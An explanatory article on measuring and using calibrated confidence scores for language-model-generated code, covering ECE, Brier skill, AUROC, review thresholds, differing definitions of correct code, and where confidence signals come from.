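# Calibrated confidence signals from language models in software engineering

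## What a calibrated confidence signal is and how it is scored

A confidence signal is a number, label or highlight meant to show how likely a piece of a model's output is to be correct. Suppose a developer has a day's worth of generated functions and two hours to check them. A good signal helps the developer spend that time on the functions most likely to be faulty. With a bad one, the developer checks the wrong functions and ships the rest with more trust than they deserve.

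Developers are short of time to review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it enters the codebase). The share of pull requests labeled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts stayed flat, so there is no sign that the thinner review let more faults through, although a change is reverted only after somebody notices a fault. Using AI to review the code may not solve the problem either. The survey and interviews in *Level Up!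 AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-driven volume.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team could use a trustworthy confidence signal. The team could accept high-confidence code after a light review, read medium-confidence code carefully, and reject low-confidence code or rewrite the prompt. The paper also shows that some confidence scores are too unreliable to use this way. The researchers had GPT-3.5, now an old model, complete thousands of single lines of code. They measured its confidence in each line as the average probability it gave to the line's tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. Only 52% of the lines with an average above 90% passed the tests.

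### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Write $Y = 1$ when an output is correct and $Y = 0$ when it is not, and let $\hat{p}$ be the probability that the signal assigns to it. The signal is perfectly calibrated if

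$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The definition of calibration comes from classification, where a model picks one label from a fixed set and that label either matches the true one or does not. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) still defines it this way for models that classify code. For models that write code, Spiess and colleagues replace "the label matches" with "the code is correct", but what "correct" should mean is disputed. For now, we will assume that every function is clearly right or wrong.

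Calibration is a property of a set of outputs. A single broken function rated 0.9 is no evidence against the signal, since one in ten functions with that rating should be broken. If forty out of a hundred functions rated 0.9 were broken, that would be strong evidence against it.

It is also separate from accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always gives its confidence as 0.7, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. The two can even move in opposite directions. When Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer image classifier with an older 5-layer one, the deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence ran well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its own. So a better coding model does not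 automatically come with better confidence numbers, and developers get little help here from the companies that release the models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent releases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. (OpenAI did publish some for GPT-4.)

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of the numbers it uses. Suppose a model has written 100 functions and 70 of them are correct. The base rate, which is the share of correct outputs in a given setting, is then 0.70. Three possible signals for these 100 functions show how discrimination differs from calibration.

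- **Signal A** assigns 0.70 to every function.
- **Signal B** assigns 0.9 to 60 functions, of which 54 are correct, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are correct.
- **Signal C** sorts the functions into the same two groups as B but assigns 0.99 to the first group and 0.8 to the second.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A rates every function at 0.70, and 70% of them are correct. B rates some functions at 0.90 and the rest at 0.40, and 90% of the first group and 40% of the second are correct. But A gives a developer no reason to check one function before another. C does, because it ranks the functions in the same order as B, but its values are far too high. Most of the functions it rates at 0.8 are broken.

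### Measuring the gap: reliability diagrams and ECE

Researchers cannot check calibration directly at each confidence value, because confidence varies continuously and a finite sample may contain only one function with a confidence of exactly 0.8137. They therefore group outputs into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the mean stated confidence in each bin with the share of its outputs that were correct.

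A reliability diagram plots the fraction of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Points for a calibrated signal lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. A has one point, at (0.7, 0.7), and B has two, at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.9), all on the diagonal. C's points are both below it, one far below at (0.8, 0.4) and the other closer at (0.99, 0.9). Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful of functions.

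Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its bin and adds the results up. With $n$ outputs in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share correct in the bin and conf its mean confidence. Zero is perfect. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives a bad case for scale: a model that always reports 1.0 and is right 20% of the time has an ECE of 0.8. For C the sum is

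$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.80| = 0.054 + 0.160 \approx 0.21.$$

For A and B it is 0.

The best-known defect of ECE is that it gives a perfect score to a signal like A, which assigns the base rate to everything. All the outputs fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the share correct both equal the base rate, so the gap is zero even though the signal doesn't distinguish one function from another. This happens in practice when recalibration methods such as Platt scaling, which fit a curve from raw scores to past outcomes, flatten a worthless score into a near-constant whose ECE looks excellent. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this "bucket collapse". Spiess and colleagues saw it often enough that they left the ECE blank in their table of rescaled results wherever the signal showed almost no skill.

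ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a signal assigns 0.74 to B's 60 good functions and 0.71 to the 40 doubtful ones, ten bins put both groups between 0.7 and 0.8. Underconfidence in one group then cancels overconfidence in the other, and the ECE is about 0.03. Fifty bins separate the groups, and the ECE of the same signal is 0.22. Narrow bins create a different problem because they hold few outputs. In a bin of ten functions with a true rate of 0.7, it is ordinary for six or eight to be correct, and ECE counts that noise as miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. A difference of a few hundredths between two published ECE values is usually weak evidence that one signal is better calibrated than the other.

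### The Brier score and skill

The older measure avoids bins altogether. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about weather forecasters who shaded their forecasts to suit the scoring system, and wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In its modern form for yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

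$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. To see why shading does not pay, suppose a function has a true chance $q$ of being correct and a signal assigns it $x$. The expected score is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

No one can control the second term. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $x = q$. Scores with this property are called proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) treats this property as the basic requirement for comparing forecasts.

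By the same formula, A scores $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, since each of its functions has $q = x = 0.7$. B scores $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.24 = 0.15$. C's score also includes the squared differences between $q$ and $x$, so it is $0.6 \times (0.09^2 + 0.09) + 0.4 \times (0.4^2 + 0.24)$, or about 0.219.

On its own, a Brier score of 0.15 is hard to read, because the base rate drives so much of it. Gros and Devanbu use the case of a rain forest: where it rains on 95% of days, someone who forecasts 95% every day gets a score below 0.05 without looking at the sky. The remedy is to measure against exactly that lazy forecaster. Always stating the base rate $r$ gives a score of $r(1-r)$, and the Brier skill score is the proportional improvement on it:

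$$\text{BSS} = \frac{r(1-r) - \text{BS}}{r(1-r)} .$$

A skill of 0 means no improvement over the lazy forecaster, 1 is perfect, and there is no lower limit. A is the lazy forecaster, so its skill is 0. B's skill is $(0.21 - 0.15)/0.21$, or about 0.29. C's is about −0.04, slightly worse than a signal that draws no distinctions.

Brier's paper already includes the reference forecast. In its worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a constant forecast of 0.3. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. His 0.42 is therefore equivalent to signal A's 0.21.

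Skill is far from perfect in most fields, and even small positive values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for good forecast quality and that the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup forecasts. By those standards, B's 0.29 is very good.

Why does C do worse than a constant when its ordering is so much better? Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into parts that answer this:

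$$\text{BS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the score of the constant base-rate forecast, 0.21 for all three signals. Discrimination is the credit for separating the functions into groups with different success rates, and it is 0.060 for both B and C. Miscalibration is the penalty for giving those groups probabilities that differ from their success rates. It is zero for B and 0.069 for C, so C's penalty slightly exceeds its credit. Nearly all of that penalty comes from the 0.8 on the doubtful functions rather than the 0.99 on the good ones.

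### AUROC

The standard measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot of hits against false alarms, but there is a simpler reading, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts as a bet. Draw one correct output and one incorrect output at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win:

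$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{correct}} > \hat{p}_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\hat{p}_{\text{correct}} = \hat{p}_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

The second term counts a tie as half a win. Guessing gets 0.5.

Pairing each of the 70 correct functions with each of the 30 incorrect ones gives 2,100 pairs. Under B, the correct function ranks higher when it is in the upper group and the incorrect one is in the lower, which happens in $54 \times 24 = 1{,}296$ pairs. Pairs within the same group are ties. There are $54 \times 6 + 16 \times 24 = 708$ of these, and each counts as half, which adds 354. The total is 1,650 out of 2,100, or about 0.79. C has the same groups in the same order, so it also scores 0.79. Under A every pair is a tie, so the score is 0.5.

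| Signal | Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 for all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 for 60, 0.4 for 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.99 for 60, 0.8 for 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.79 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change under any rescaling that keeps that order, and it can't detect C's poor calibration. Real signals can have the same problem. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested a range of confidence scores on generated code, and one of them, which measures how similar several generated answers are to each other, had a reasonable AUROC but poor calibration on SQL and Java. Brier had earlier found a mild case in weather forecasting. Over 85 forecasts, rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but the forecaster's scale still needed adjusting.

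### From a probability to a decision

A developer who sees a confidence score of 0.8 still has to decide whether to inspect the function. The developer can calculate a cut-off for that decision from the effort a check takes and the harm a missed fault would do.

Let $p$ be the stated probability that a function is correct, $L$ the cost of a fault that slips through, $c$ the cost of reviewing the function, and $d$ the chance that a review catches a fault if there is one. Without review, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. With review, the developer pays $c$ for certain, and a fault still escapes with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$, so the expected loss is $c + (1-p)(1-d)L$. Review is the cheaper option when

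$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{dL}.$$

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and catches half of all faults, and a missed fault adds 80 minutes of work later. Then $c/(dL) = 10/40$, so the rule is to check every function with a stated probability of being correct below 0.75. Skipping a faulty function loses 30 minutes on average (the 40 that a review would save, less the 10 it takes), while reviewing a sound one loses 10, which gives the same threshold of $30/(30 + 10) = 0.75$. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the best threshold for a calibrated model depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of error.

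Signal A gives every function 0.70, so a developer who applies the rule checks all 100. That takes 1,000 minutes and catches 15 of the 30 faults, saving 1,200 minutes, for a net gain of 200. With B, the developer checks the 40 functions at 0.4. This takes 400 minutes and catches 12 of the 24 faults there, saving 960 minutes, for a net gain of 560. With C, both values are above 0.75, so the developer checks nothing and gains nothing. With a signal that identified exactly the 30 faulty functions, the developer would gain 900 minutes.

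So C is less useful than a constant, even though it contains all the information in B. The harm does not depend on this threshold. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* uses 0.8 as the confidence at which developers are most likely to deploy code without further review. C gives 40 functions that confidence, and 24 of them are broken.

C does no harm, though, if a missed fault loses the developer 120 minutes instead of 80. The threshold then rises to 0.83, and a developer using C checks the same 40 functions as a developer using B. The two signals lead to different decisions only when the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.8 or between 0.9 and 0.99. A wrong confidence value matters when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, which depends on how much time checks and missed faults take up. This is also the best argument for the Brier score as a general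 measure. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot a signal's loss at every possible threshold, a graph known as a Murphy curve, and the area under the curve equals the Brier score. The score is in effect an average over all the developers who might use the signal, with their different thresholds. One objection is that many of these thresholds are unrealistic, since no team would accept code with a 5% chance of being right. Flores and colleagues offer a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, which seems the better choice for a team that can at least estimate the range its own threshold falls in.

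Good discrimination also makes the decision less sensitive to errors in $L$ and $d$, which are guesses. With B, the developer checks the 40 doubtful functions and leaves the rest whenever the time lost to a missed fault is between about 34 and 200 minutes. With A, the decision for every function depends on whether 0.70 is above or below the threshold, so reducing the time lost to a missed fault from 80 minutes to 60 switches the developer from checking every function to checking none.

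A calibrated confidence value is still an average over all the outputs that receive it. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes both a bubble sort and a homomorphic encryption scheme (encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it). The model can be calibrated overall but overconfident on the hard task and underconfident on the easy one. Suppose B's 60 functions at 0.9 consist of 40 simple ones, all correct, and 20 intricate ones, of which 14 are correct. B's ECE is still zero, but the intricate functions have a true rate of 0.70, which is below the threshold, so checking them would gain another 40 minutes.

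### When ranking is enough

Many teams do not decide function by function whether a review is worth the time. They have a fixed amount of time, such as an afternoon that allows 40 reviews, so the developer reviews the functions with the lowest confidence first. B and C rank the same 40 functions lowest, so the developer gains 560 minutes with either one. A does not rank the functions, so the developer picks 40 at random, catches 6 faults on average, and gains 80 minutes. Miscalibration does no harm here, and AUROC is a sensible way to compare signals. If the team knows in advance that it can review 40 functions, a better comparison is to count the faults among the 40 lowest-ranked functions.

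Flores and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers in general: ranking measures suit a fixed quota, while the Brier score suits decisions made one at a time when the harm from errors is uncertain. They think the second situation is more common, but that researchers mostly use metrics suited to other situations. In their survey of 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score such as the Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense go further and call AUROC less useful for deployment. That is too sweeping for code review, where reviewers normally have a fixed amount of attention to give.

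Even with a fixed budget, inaccurate probabilities are harmless only if a fault would waste about the same amount of time wherever it occurs. Suppose a fault would waste 600 minutes in a payment function from the upper group, but 80 minutes in a log-formatting function from the lower group. By B's numbers, the expected losses are $0.1 \times 600 = 60$ minutes and $0.6 \times 80 = 48$ minutes, so the developer should open the payment function first. By C's numbers, they are 6 and 16 minutes, so the developer opens the logging function instead.

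A ranking also doesn't help anyone decide how large the budget should be. After the 40 doubtful functions, the next one in B's order has a 10% chance of a fault. Reviewing it takes ten minutes and saves four on average, so the developer should stop. C's order is the same, but by its numbers even the first review would save only eight minutes, so the developer would never start.

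## What counts as correct code

A confidence of 0.8 is the probability of some event. So far the event has been that a function is "right", but developers and researchers use at least six definitions of right, and the same code can satisfy one and fail another. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database. Each row below describes a different version of that function. (A maintainer is someone who decides which changes enter a project.)

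| Event | How the code satisfies it | What the same code fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | It is identical to what the project's own programmer wrote | The tests, because one of them needs a server that is down |
| Passing the tests | It finds the right customer in every test | Security: a visitor can type database commands into the name field and read the whole table |
| Acceptance by the developer | The developer glances at it and keeps it | The tests: it crashes on an empty name |
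| Freedom from security flaws | It handles hostile input safely | The tests: it searches the suppliers instead of the customers |
| A maintainer's willingness to merge | It is tidy, tested and in the project's style | The user's intent: partial names were supposed to match too |
| Agreement with the user's intent | It does what the user wanted | Merging: the project already has a search function that does this |

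The definition of correctness also sets the base rate, which is the share of code that counts as correct. A signal calibrated for one definition will usually be miscalibrated for another, even when the code and the stated probabilities are the same.

### Exact match and passing tests

Exact match is the easiest test of correctness to run because it needs only the original code, but it is too strict. With ordinary numbers, `total += 1` and `total = total + 1` do the same thing, but only one of them can match the original.

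Spiess and colleagues measured both exact matches and test results on the same completions. They used DyPyBench, a collection of 50 popular open-source Python projects with test suites, and picked 1,988 functions in which the tests run every line. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original line in 24% of cases and passed all the tests in 33%. The researchers report that about half of the passing lines did not match the original, and that 6.89% of the exact matches failed tests even though the original code is supposed to pass. They traced these failures to flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code depending on network conditions or test order.

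These figures are not quite consistent. If 6.89% of the exact matches failed, then 22.3% of all completions both matched and passed, and 10.9% passed without matching, so exact match missed a third of the passing lines rather than half. "Half" is correct if the 6.89% is a share of all completions, but then more than a quarter of the exact matches failed their tests, and flakiness is a much bigger problem than the paper suggests. On either reading, exact match marks a lot of working code as wrong.

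A confidence score calibrated for exact match would therefore average 0.24 on these lines, nine percentage points below their pass rate. Spiess and colleagues found that raw scores for completions were well calibrated only for exact match. This fits how models are trained. They learn to predict the next piece of text as a programmer wrote it, so their probabilities concern the text more directly than what the code does.

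Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and they can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but equally valid solution. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message when the request never mentioned any wording.

### Acceptance by the developer

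A coding tool can easily record whether a developer accepts a completion, and Spiess and colleagues suggest these logs as one source of data for correcting confidence scores. But a developer may accept a faulty line because fixing it is quicker than typing a new one, or dismiss a good line because it arrived too late. Checking retention (whether the line is still there a day or a month later) removes some of these cases, but not the faults that nobody has noticed.

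Acceptance is also weaker evidence of correctness when reviewers have less time to review the code. At the company He and colleagues followed, where approvals without comment became more common, a confidence signal calibrated on approvals would partly predict how busy the reviewers were.

### Working code and safe code

Functional tests usually use ordinary input, so code can pass all of them and still be open to attack. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* compares models' confidence that their code works with their confidence that it is secure. The researchers gave three models 100 Python tasks, each of which invites a particular kind of vulnerability. They collected 20 answers per task from each model at each of six randomness settings, for a total of 36,000 programs, and ran functional tests and attacks on every program. In separate requests,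 they asked the model how likely the program was to work and how likely it was to be secure. A program counted as secure only if it passed the functional tests and no attack succeeded.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Counted as secure | ECE for function | ECE for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 14.0% | 0.55–0.59 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 16.8% | 0.42–0.44 | 0.16–0.17 |
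| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.0% | 6.2% | 0.77–0.78 | 0.24–0.25 |

None of these models was close to calibrated for function, so the study contains no direct example of a model that is calibrated for function but not for safety. The pass rates still show that, on these tasks, calibration for function does not carry over to safety. A signal perfectly calibrated for function would average 0.54 on Gemini's programs, but only 16.8% of them were secure, so the signal would overstate their safety by 37 percentage points on average.

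The researchers conclude that models judge whether code is secure better than whether it works. They suggest that whether a program runs often depends on things outside the code, such as a missing library or the test setup, while an unsafe call is visible in the code itself. This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because the researchers told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests when they asked about security, then scored every broken program as insecure. About 39% of GPT-4o-mini's working programs were secure (14.0 out of 35.6). If the model had always answered 0.39, it would have been right on average about the question it was asked, but its ECE would still have been 0.25.

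The researchers also recalculated the scores using only programs that passed the functional tests, so that the question asked matched the event being scored. Security ECE fell by 31% to 39% from the higher of the paper's two sets of starting values, reaching 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen and 0.15 for Gemini. Confidence is still better calibrated for security than for function, but an average error of 0.29 is much too large to justify a team skipping reviews.

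In the study, average token probability was very poorly calibrated, with a security ECE of about 0.80 for the two models that provided it. The best signal, with an ECE of almost zero, was the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the functional tests and withstood the attacks. However, this share is not a forecast, because it is calculated from the results it is supposed to predict.

Whether a repair helped can depend on how "secure" is defined. When GPT-4o-mini repaired programs with low security confidence, the share of working programs that were secure rose from 23% to 30%. But the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell from 6.9% to 3.7%, because the repairs broke so many of them.

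### Code that a maintainer would merge

Many coding models now work as agents that read and edit files and run commands over many steps, then produce a patch, a proposed set of changes to existing code. The usual benchmarks grade the patch by running tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, checked how often maintainers would agree with the grade. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

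After adjusting for that 68%, METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the passing patches. The adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people, but the unadjusted rate is more relevant to a signal that predicts a maintainer's decision. If a patch has a 0.9 chance of passing the tests, and maintainers accept similar passing patches at the unadjusted rate, its chance of being merged is between 0.30 and 0.45. A developer who skips review for scores above 0.75 would skip this patch if the score were its chance of passing the tests, but would review it if the score were its chance of being merged.

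Of the patches that passed the tests, maintainers rejected some for poor style and others because they broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the issue. The tests seem to wrongly reject patches less often than they wrongly accept them. METR did a small check of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The 68% figure suggests that whether a patch is accepted depends on the reviewer as well as the code, so a confidence signal for acceptance has to account for both. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. The conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks and the agents had one attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback. The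 newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact rate is out of date.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a patch. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that a patch that fails one should not be merged. A patch passes if it clears every blocker.

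One of their tasks shows how working code can fail. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the error stream. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest straight to the error stream. The user sees the same output, but if someone later changes where the helper sends its text, these messages will be split between two places, so the maintainers' criteria block the patch.

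Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version of FrontierCode with 43% more blockers. At its launch in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This score isn't a merge rate, because patches that fail a blocker score zero and the others get partial credit. At least 45.5% of patches must therefore have cleared every blocker. The published scores also don't separate patches that didn't work from working ones that a maintainer would refuse, so METR's study is better evidence on the gap between tests and merging.

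A merge doesn't prove that code is sound. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change merged in the original project, and Cognition's checks often found subtle edge cases in the original changes. In one original change, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability.

### What the user meant

A patch can do exactly what the prompt says and still not be what the user wanted. Cognition gives the example of a prompt that describes a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part. Most users would want both fixed, but a patch that fixes only the first would still pass tests based only on the prompt. The benchmark deliberately includes such cases. Task descriptions in its first version were about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, so an agent had to work out more for itself.

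This raises a problem for low confidence, because a signal may be low when the code is fine and the request was unclear. Let $r$ be the chance that the model has understood the request as the user meant it, and $s$ the chance that the code correctly does what the model understood. If code written for the wrong reading never happens to suit the user, then

$$P(\text{code does what the user wanted}) = r \times s .$$

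Suppose a user asks for code that sorts customers by name, and the model can't tell whether that means first name or family name. It picks family name. The probability that it interpreted the request correctly is $r = 0.5$, the probability that the code correctly implements that interpretation is $s = 0.98$, and the product is 0.49. A clear request for a difficult date calculation, with $r = 1$ and $s = 0.49$, gives the same signal, but the developer should respond differently. Reading the sorting code line by line will probably reveal no errors, while asking the user which name they meant could raise the probability to 0.98. The date request needs no clarification, so the developer needs to check the code.

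Low confidence can mean that the prompt was unclear, but only if the model is predicting something that depends on what somebody wanted. Ambiguity matters a great deal when the model predicts whether code will pass tests it has not seen, because whoever wrote the tests had one reading of the prompt in mind. It doesn't matter when the model predicts whether the program will run without crashing.

Spiess and colleagues suggest rejecting the code or rewriting the prompt, which covers both cases but doesn't tell the developer which one applies. A tool could show $r$ and $s$ separately. It could also restate the request in each of its possible senses and check whether the confidence rises. Neither would help with a model that failed to detect the second meaning, since it would assign high confidence to wrong code. FrontierCode's scores show that agents often fall short of what maintainers want,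 but they measure patches rather than confidence, so they can't show how often low confidence would have warned the developer.

### Summaries of code

Models also explain code in written summaries, which have no tests to pass. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024) treated a summary as correct if it was sufficiently similar to one that a human wrote. This choice had some support from earlier research, which found that programmers understood code better with human-written summaries than with machine-written ones.

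They measured similarity with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and used human ratings for 210 Java methods to help set a cut-off for "similar enough". They tested three models, all now old, on 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python methods. Only 13% to 26% of the summaries met the cut-off. Average token probability was far too high, with an ECE between 0.31 and 0.68 and a negative skill score in every case. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to between 0.01 and 0.03, but raised the skill score to only 0.03 to 0.11. The corrected probabilities were about right on average but separated good summaries from bad ones only modestly.

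These results also depend on the cut-off for counting a summary as correct, which was 0.49. The researchers considered a stricter cut-off of 0.89 for cautious developers. Fewer of the same summaries would then count as correct, so a confidence signal fitted to the lower cut-off would be too high.

A summary can be true without closely matching the one a human wrote, as an example from Virk and colleagues shows. One summary contained nothing false but left out information that the method's developer had thought necessary. Its raw confidence was almost the same as that of a good summary (the two values were 0.82 and 0.81). After correction, the good summary had 0.87 and the incomplete one 0.42. The corrected values are better estimates of similarity to the human summary, but a developer who took 0.42 to mean "probably false" would be mistaken. Taking a high value to mean "probably true" is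 a more dangerous error, because a summary that has "returns true if the list is empty" where the human wrote "is not empty" is very similar to the original and completely wrong.

Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, use a different standard of correctness for summaries of programs in COBOL, an old business language. They asked experts whether each summary was acceptable for operational use, considering both accuracy and omissions. This standard seems closer to what a developer needs when the code has no other documentation.

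### What a signal has to state

A developer can't interpret a bare "80%" without knowing the event, and two other things can change its meaning just as much.

Whether code counts as correct depends partly on the unit being judged. If a patch contains ten functions, each with a 0.95 chance of being correct, and faults occur independently, the chance that the whole patch is correct is about 0.60. Calibration can also vary with the unit. Spiess and colleagues found that models were well calibrated for single tokens but not for whole lines.

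The other is the population, the set of past outputs of which 80% were correct. In the same study, GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 72% of the short programming exercises in the MBPP benchmark, but on 33% of the lines from real projects. A signal fixed at 72% would be calibrated on the exercises and 39 points too high on the projects.

Changing the population often changes the unit and event too. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* also tested the three models on fixing known vulnerabilities in existing projects, in four programming languages. In the main comparison, every model had a security ECE of 0.70 or higher, far above its ECE on the self-contained programs. Some of the increase came from patches that did not build, which the researchers counted as insecure whatever their content. Among the patches that did build, the ECE was still about 0.5.

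A usable signal would therefore come with a description such as "In Python projects like yours, 80% of this model's single-line completions with this score passed the project's tests." The developer can see that the number does not cover security and may not hold for a whole patch or the next version of the model. For a signal about merging, the description also needs a date, because METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

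## Where a model's confidence comes from

A model's confidence score can come from its token probabilities, from asking it about its own code, from its internal activations, or from generating several answers and comparing them. Each source measures something that tends to go along with correctness, rather than correctness itself.

| Source | Calculation | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures |
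|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Mean or product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Token probabilities | Almost none | How predictable the text is |
| Verbalized confidence | A probability that the model writes out on request | Text only | One short request | The model's stated judgment of its code |
| Probability of "True" | Probability of the token "True" as the answer to "Is this code correct?" | Token probabilities | One short request | A similar judgment, on a finer scale |
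| Activation classifier | Output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal values | The model's weights | Past outputs with known results, and training | Whatever in the model's internal state went along with past success |
| Agreement in text | Average similarity of several answers | Text only | Several more answers | How consistently the model writes the same code |
| Agreement in behavior | Share of inputs on which several answers give the same result | Text, and a safe place to run code | Several more answers, and running them | How consistently the programs do the same thing |

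### Token probability

A language model writes code one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Spiess and colleagues combined the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the tokens in an output in two ways:

$$p_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

Both take almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the token probabilities. Their product is the probability that the model would write exactly this text if it picked each token at random according to its probabilities.

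The mean token probability barely drops when a single token has a low probability. If a line has 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.30, the mean is 0.96 and the product is 0.25. But the product also shrinks as the text gets longer. A function of 200 tokens, each at 0.99, has a product of only 0.13.

Both problems show up in the raw results for GPT-3.5. On single-line completions, 33% of which passed the tests, the mean had an ECE of 0.46 and the product 0.15. The mean was far too high, and lines it rated above 90% passed only 52% of the time. On the MBPP exercises, where the model wrote whole functions and 72% passed, the mean did better than the product, with an ECE of 0.14 compared with 0.71. The product must have been close to zero for nearly every function. Across GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all long out of date, the ECE of these two scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

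Token probability describes the text of the code, and code with different text can behave the same way, so a better way of combining the token probabilities would not fix everything. If a model is equally likely to write `total += 1` and `total = total + 1`, the product of the token probabilities for either line cannot exceed 0.5, even when both lines are right.

A model can assign high probability to a wrong line of code if programmers often make the same mistake in similar places. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete a function called `clear`, which takes an optional tag. It wrote an incorrect line, `self.jobs[:] = [job for job in self.jobs if job.tag != tag]`, with a mean token probability of 91%. The line uses a very common way to remove items from a list in Python.

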